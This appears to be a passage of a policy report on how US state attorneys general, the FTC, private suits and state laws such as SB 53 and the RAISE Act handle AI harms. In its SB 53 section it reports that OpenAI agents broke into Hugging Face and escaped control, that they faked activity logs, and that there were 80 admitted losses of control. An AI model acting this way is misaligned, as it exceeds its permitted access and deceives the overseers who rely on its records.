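AGs have little experience of telling companies how to design things. Cox and colleagues classified the conduct terms that states won in 2014 and found that nearly nine-tenths fell into five simple types: promises to obey the law, bans on some kind of business, orders to stop the disputed conduct, orders to stop making certain claims, and disclosure requirements. Only 2.6% were about training employees.

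In the AI suits, AGs are asking for much more. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. Researchers have not agreed on a test for that alignment. An AG or a judge would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, and a mistake could block useful research or allow a dangerous model.

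AGs can hire experts, as Delaware's did when it reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, and a company that negotiates its own terms will normally reject unworkable ones. Negotiation protects the company better than it protects the public, because the company may also reject workable terms that cost too much.

An AG can avoid some of the difficulty by requiring a result and letting the company decide how to achieve it. Meta, for example, has to answer 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours. A chatbot maker could similarly promise that its product will respond to signs of suicidal thinking in a set share of test conversations. Somebody would still have to choose the conversations and the share, and a regulator with permanent technical staff would probably do that better than a team of litigators.

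### Ambition, party and donations

An AG with plans for higher office has a reason to choose cases that make headlines. Spitzer and Cuomo both became governor of New York. The New York Sun's *Blue Sky Justice?* accused Spitzer of using a vague law to advance his career, though it conceded that some of his cases probably stopped real abuses. But ambition does not explain most of what AGs do. Even the offices that won the most money in 2014 brought many cases against tiny businesses, and few voters will have heard about those cases.

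Partisanship is a more serious concern in the AI cases. At least 12 state AGs have sued OpenAI or the maker of Character.AI, and ten of the 12 are Republicans. The exceptions are Kris Mayes of Arizona and Rob Bonta of California. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the technology newsletter Platformer, describes "a notable partisan cast" in the October suits, in which Mayes was the only Democrat.

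The count exaggerates the partisan divide. The eight October suits share lawyers and much of their text, so they are closer to one decision than eight. In June, New York's AG, Letitia James, a Democrat, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers advertising, health data, sycophancy and the treatment of minors. Many Democrats are therefore investigating the same conduct but have not sued. The Republicans who have sued are also going against their own president, who wants states to do less about AI.

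Party politics could still affect how the cases end. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, describes separate Democratic and Republican coalitions. If the two groups demanded different terms, a developer could settle with the more lenient group and present that group's terms as the national standard.

Technology companies that develop AI have also given more than $2 million to the Democratic and Republican AGs' campaign associations since the start of 2025, according to Moore (2026) in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*.

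- Google, Meta and Amazon gave each association the same amount in the second quarter of 2026: $250,000, $200,000 and $125,000 respectively.
- OpenAI gave the Democrats $200,000 in two payments and the Republicans $75,000.
- Anthropic gave the Republicans $250,000 in May 2026, its first gift to either group.
- xAI gave the Democrats $25,000 that same month, while it was suing Bonta and he was investigating it.

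The donations did not prevent the cases. Meta gave money in April and went to trial in August, and AGs from both parties have sued OpenAI. Equal gifts to both sides look more like an attempt to buy access than to help one party win. A critic would worry most about an investigation that an AG quietly drops or never opens, and campaign records would not show that.

### Who gets the money?

Some states hire private law firms on a contingency fee, paying them a share of whatever they win. The practice grew out of the tobacco litigation, which earned private lawyers $30 billion in fees, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Trial Lawyers, Inc*. The firms also have political ties. Copland's *State-Sponsored Lawsuits Are Trial Bar's New Cash Cow* notes that firms specialising in investor class actions have been among the biggest donors to the Democratic AGs' association.

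Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) reports that the practice has spread to technology. Firms go to AGs' conferences to pitch lawsuits they have already prepared. One of them, Edelson, typically charges 20%. Norton Rose Fulbright could earn up to $371 million for helping Texas reach a $1.38 billion privacy settlement with Google. The settlement did not require Google to change its business practices.

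A percentage fee gives a law firm little reason to care about settlement terms that change a company's conduct. Suppose an AI developer offers a state either $100 million and no changes, or $40 million and outside testing of its models. At 20%, the firm would earn $20 million from the first offer and $8 million from the second, even if the testing would do far more for the public.

Private lawyers appeared in only ten state cases in 2014, or 1.5%. But those cases, and two similar ones in South Carolina, fit the criticism. Only three of the 12 produced any conduct terms, compared with about 96% of all state cases. The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), the US Chamber of Commerce's campaign against what it sees as excessive litigation, often criticizes these arrangements but concedes that they are the exception. They are more common in suits against technology companies. In 2025, Nebraska,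 Minnesota, Kentucky, Arkansas and Utah used private firms to sue online platforms, and Florida is using one against OpenAI.

Private firms do not always put money first. Motley Rice represents states that sued Meta, and the Meta settlement has unusually detailed conduct terms. An AG can also reduce the problem by paying lawyers by the hour or negotiating conduct terms before discussing money. Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's AG, told Bloomberg Government that small states prefer contingency fees because they do not want to risk taxpayers' money.

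Critics also accuse AGs of neglecting victims. Lemos argues that an AG's other interests conflict with those of the consumers the office collects money for. The 2014 data mostly contradict this. In the 140 cases where Cox and colleagues could compare compensation with what consumers had paid or lost, consumers received less than the full purchase price in only two. The first AI settlements are less generous, since neither the Pieces nor the Earnest agreement guaranteed consumers any money.

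### Large offices and small ones

The California Department of Justice's *2025 SLAA Report* (2025) counts nearly 6,000 authorised positions in the department, which the AG runs, including police officers and technology specialists. Hilgers has six or seven consumer lawyers on any given day. Bonta is building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), and most states could not afford a comparable one. Gibson Dunn observes that many AGs have larger enforcement budgets, but the smallest offices may still be unable to hire engineers.

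Larger states do not always enforce more, because an AG's priorities matter as well as the budget. California's AG resolved only two of the 2014 cases, although the state's cities and counties also enforce consumer law. Virginia, then the twelfth-largest state, was a non-enforcer, while Vermont, the second-smallest, was one of the nine heavy enforcers.

State attorneys general differ in capacity, so their residents are not equally protected. A teenager in a state with an active office may get an injunction and an age check, while one in a state that doesn't enforce depends on the company choosing to change its product everywhere. Joint cases help, but nine offices held almost half of the leadership positions in the 2014 multistate cases, so the system relies on a few offices that choose to do the work.

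### Are AGs faster than agencies?

*Using State Consumer Protection Law to Advance National Public Health*, an article defending these suits, calls consumer protection laws "comparatively nimble" because AGs can apply a broad ban to a new problem without writing a rule first. The Pieces agreement supports this, since Texas reached it without an AI-specific law. But the Meta case lasted longer than many rulemakings. A broad ban lets an AG start quickly, but when the case ends depends more on how willing the company is to fight.

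A settlement is also easier to revise than a statute, as defenders say, if both sides agree to the change. But the last terms of the research analyst settlement survived for 22 years, partly because the SEC opposed some of the banks' requests. States put a time limit on conduct terms in only 6.3% of their 2014 cases, while the FTC normally used 20 years and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau five. Terms for a chatbot could be out of date within a year or two, so an AI settlement should have a fixed review date.

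The claim that AGs act where federal agencies will not has better support. James sued the operator of Zelle after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped its own case. States also resolved more consumer cases in 2018 than in 2014, while federal enforcement was weakening. Danielle Citron, a law professor, similarly described AGs as pioneers in privacy who filled gaps in federal law. In the 2014 data, however, the FTC was far more active on privacy than the states, so probably only a few AG offices were doing this.

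### What an auditor or a judge can fix

Two safeguards could make these settlements more trustworthy. An independent auditor, like Meta's, checks whether a company keeps its promises. In a published judgment, a court hears both sides and explains whether the AG was right to accuse the company. Both sides want a consent judgment, so it does not test the accusation.

| Objection | Does an independent auditor answer it? | Does a published judgment answer it? |
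|---|---|---|
| The public has no say | Only if the auditor's reports are public | Partly, because the court gives reasons and a higher court can review them |
| Companies settle weak cases | No | Yes, but only for companies that refuse to settle |
| Lawyers design products badly | Partly, by finding terms that do not work | Partly, because the judge can hear experts from both sides |
| Politics affects the choice of target | No | No |
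| Private lawyers prefer cash | No, because the audit starts after the deal | Partly, because the judge and not the firm decides on the remedy |
| Small offices lack expertise | Yes, while the audit lasts, if the company pays for it | Partly, because other states can reuse the reasoning |

An auditor is most useful for reading technical evidence, which is where the AG is weakest. But the auditor checks only the terms the parties have agreed to. Meta's auditor could report that the company enforces its two-hour limit perfectly without asking whether two hours is the right limit.

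Neither safeguard affects an AG's choice of whom to investigate, because a company that an AG leaves alone never appears in an audit or a judgment. An AG could make that choice easier to check by publishing a short explanation whenever the office closes an AI investigation without acting. Companies that had done nothing wrong might object to the publicity, so the office could omit their names but still describe the product and the complaint.

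## Who else could enforce against AI harms?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over deception anywhere in the country, and injured people can sue for damages. Congress could also create an AI regulator, but it has not done so. California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but only state attorneys general (AGs) can collect the main penalties. The laws also give AGs some information that the AGs would otherwise have to demand.

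| Route | Who acts | On what information | With what sanction | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The AG | Published safety plans, incident reports, tips from staff | Up to $1 million per violation | In force for 11 months, with no known penalty |
| RAISE Act, New York | The AG and a new state office | Much the same, plus details of ownership | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Registration open, in force from 1 January 2027 |
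| FTC | A federal commission | Complaints and compulsory demands | Nationwide orders, but rarely a fine for a first offence | Cases over false claims and a study of companion chatbots |
| Private suits | Users, families and groups of consumers | Documents the other side must hand over after a suit begins | Damages, and sometimes conduct terms | Some settlements, many of them confidential |
| Federal AI regulator | Nobody yet | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill | No law |

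### Safety plans with legal force

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
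- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone;
- send the same office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about following their plan, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

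SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. The law therefore does little about most of the harms that AGs have sued over. The definition does not cover a voice-cloning scam against one person or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself.

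The duty to follow the plan is the most useful one for an enforcer. The company designs its own safeguards, instead of leaving that to litigators, and the state can seek a penalty if the company ignores them. But a vague plan is harder to break than a precise one. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputes this and says the relevant wording in its safety policy was ambiguous. If courts accepted this kind of defence, developers would have a reason to write ambiguous plans.

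Legislators also softened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept risk assessments of internal models from the public.

### The attack that nobody had to report

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, six months after SB 53 took effect. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

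Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

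Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so deception is the only ground that could apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception stronger than it looked at the hearing, but the state would still have to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

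The law's wording makes it least useful when the state knows little about an incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot tell whether an incident signals a wider danger until they have the details a report is supposed to supply. The two would require reports of lost control or stolen models even if no harm followed. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

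Supporters and critics also disagree about whether anyone can check compliance with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risk while letting government verify what they say. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify anything, so enforcement will depend on press reports, tips and the AG's suspicions. The text of the law favours ARI on this point, because the state can receive and review reports but SB 53 does not require an outside audit or give anyone a right to inspect a laboratory. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits and a means of shutting models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In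 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What an AG gains from a reporting duty

An AG who relies on a subpoena must first learn that something went wrong, then argue with the company about what it will hand over. California's dispute with OpenAI shows that this process can produce little at first. Under a reporting duty, a company's failure to report is itself a violation.

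The published plan also helps the AG bring a deception case. It records what the company promised, so the AG needs only evidence of what the company did. If the company redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, so the AG knows that the missing text exists and can demand it.

California's incident reports must give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. That is enough to start an investigation but far from enough to win a case. Arnold and Llerena list what a useful account of the Hugging Face attack would need, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI noticed the breach and whether there were earlier warnings. They conclude that governments will still need investigative powers.

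Which office holds the reports also matters. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which could include the AG. But the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries about internal models, which the office must restrict to staff who need to see them. Internal models are often more capable than public ones, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents escaped.

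Employees can go directly to the AG, but SB 53 protects them only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. The gap is serious, but "illusion" somewhat overstates it, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report a breach of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team has less protection if she reports something dangerous that breaks no law.

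Penalties under SB 53 could be much larger than under California's unfair competition law. If all 80 incidents in which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents had been reportable, and it had reported none, the maximum would be $80 million under SB 53. Under the unfair competition law it would be $400,000 if a court counted by incident. But Rob Bonta, the state's AG, based his November suit on unfair competition and public nuisance, and he does not appear to have sought an SB 53 penalty from anyone. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

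From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents, and the AG must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports, both without names.

### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, shows that the act copies much of SB 53, including the thresholds and the four kinds of incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

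New York's version is stricter in several ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Consumers cannot sue under the act.

The larger difference is a permanent regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write further reporting rules, so it could act without waiting for the legislature to close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. It can share incident reports and summaries about internal models with the AG. It can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership statement. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes passing the reports to other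 states through a platform that state financial regulators already have.

The office is very new and got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The same article reports Hochul's suggestion that the state could require an AI "kill switch". Large developers, which could begin registering on 10 November, have to pay for the office's work, which should help.

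A week later Letitia James, New York's AG, announced her own unit to enforce the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the AG's office, will lead it and that hiring is under way. The unit will also handle digital scams and privacy and, from June 2027, enforce protections for children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Without waiting for the act, James asked AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)).

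### The Federal Trade Commission

A single FTC case can protect customers in every state, so it avoids the territorial limits on an AG's lawsuit.

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false advertising. In September 2024 it announced five at once, under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC continued to bring such cases after the change of government, taking action in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate on general text. The federal case went further on this point than Texas did with Pieces Technologies, because Texas never established whether the company's advertised error rate was true.

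The FTC has retreated mainly from cases that blame a toolmaker for what its users might do. For example, it cancelled its order against the review-writing company Rytr. President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, leaving it with less internal disagreement and less independence from the White House.

The FTC's largest step on chatbots was an inquiry in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from keeping users engaged. The FTC can issue such orders without the factual basis that an AG's subpoena normally needs, and the answers could support a report, a rule or a lawsuit. But the states went to court faster, and within 14 months of the orders at least a dozen AGs had sued OpenAI or Character Technologies.

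The FTC also has weaker sanctions than many AGs. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, only for breaking an existing order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way of getting refunds for consumers. Congress can fill such gaps for particular harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC has been able to enforce that duty with fines since May 2026.

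Some states are building substitutes for federal agencies. Cleary Gottlieb reports that Newsom chose Rohit Chopra, a former FTC commissioner and former head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to run a new California agency covering scams, online privacy and predatory practices. It was due to open in July 2026 and could do some of the state AG's current work.

### Private suits and the arbitration clause

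Private plaintiffs have already won changes and payments, but much of what they won is undisclosed. Several families who sued Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms, so other companies cannot copy them. In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in which a radio host could not show that ChatGPT's false statement about him had caused any loss. School districts have concentrated on social media companies, and the Meta settlement left the districts free to continue.

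Class actions, in which one case covers many people, have done better when the law allows large damages for each injury. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate copying. A New Yorker deceived by a chatbot maker can usually claim only her actual loss or $50.

A class action can also lead to limits on a company's conduct. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, settled a suit by Massachusetts renters for about $2.3 million. The renters alleged that its algorithm disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords its usual score for voucher holders. Massachusetts's AG obtained a similar result from the lender Earnest a year later.

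Many consumers cannot bring such a case because the terms they accepted send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. OpenAI's terms for American consumers do this unless a user opts out within 30 days. The Supreme Court upheld bans on class actions in arbitration clauses in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). If 200,000 people each paid $60 for an AI feature that did not exist, hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover that amount, so the company would probably keep most of the $12 million.

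An AG never accepted those terms. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let a federal agency seek relief in court for an employee who had signed an arbitration agreement, because the agency had not signed it. By the same reasoning, an AG can ask a court to order the return of the whole $12 million.

Arbitration clauses are less effective against the most serious claims. A person attacked by a chatbot user never agreed to the chatbot company's terms, and children can often cancel contracts they sign. Companies may still try to enforce their terms. A mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character Technologies had relied on terms her teenage son accepted, including a $100 limit on its liability.

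### A federal regulator

A licensing body would deal with developers that refuse to settle. A developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing a model, so delay would hurt the developer instead of the state, which is now the one harmed by delay while it tries to prove its case. No American agency has this power over AI.

Several proposals come part of the way:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day.
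- The Great American AI Act, the House draft that would suspend state laws on model development, would also set up a federal framework. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).
- A Senate draft from September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models.
- A bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Politico published it in October. Safety advocates objected that outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic has promised to rewrite.

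All unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes a strong bill more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it and he wants fewer state rules. A compromise might trade federal safety duties for limits on state power. Even if Congress and the president agreed quickly, the federal government would still have to staff an agency and write rules, so the states are likely to do most of the enforcement during 2027.

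### Settlement first, rule second?

New York's stock research and student loan cases suggest that an AG's settlement works best as a first step, since Congress soon turned some of the terms into rules for every firm. The Marsh ban on contingent commissions had no such follow-up and did not last.

With AI, by contrast, California passed its rule before the first serious incident, which fell outside that rule. Bonta then sued under much older laws. He has since joined a state senator in introducing a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). His allegation that OpenAI disclosed only some of its incidents could help that bill as Merrill's emails helped the case for reform, because it is evidence that voluntary disclosure left legislators with incomplete information.

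AGs can sometimes write rules. Colorado's AG has proposed rules on chatbots and on AI that makes important decisions about people. Business groups objected that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). In New Jersey, the AG's civil rights division adopted rules confirming that automated tools can cause illegal disparate impact (Orrick's *State Attorney General Update*, 2026). Those rules apply to lenders, landlords and employers across the state, whereas the Massachusetts agreement with Earnest binds one lender. Colorado's process also gave companies a chance to object in public, which a settlement does not.

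Rules still need someone to enforce them. After the research analyst scandal, the new industry rules applied to every bank, but analysts' bias fell sharply only at the banks that had also settled. Three states now have rules for frontier developers, and none appears to have penalised a company under them.
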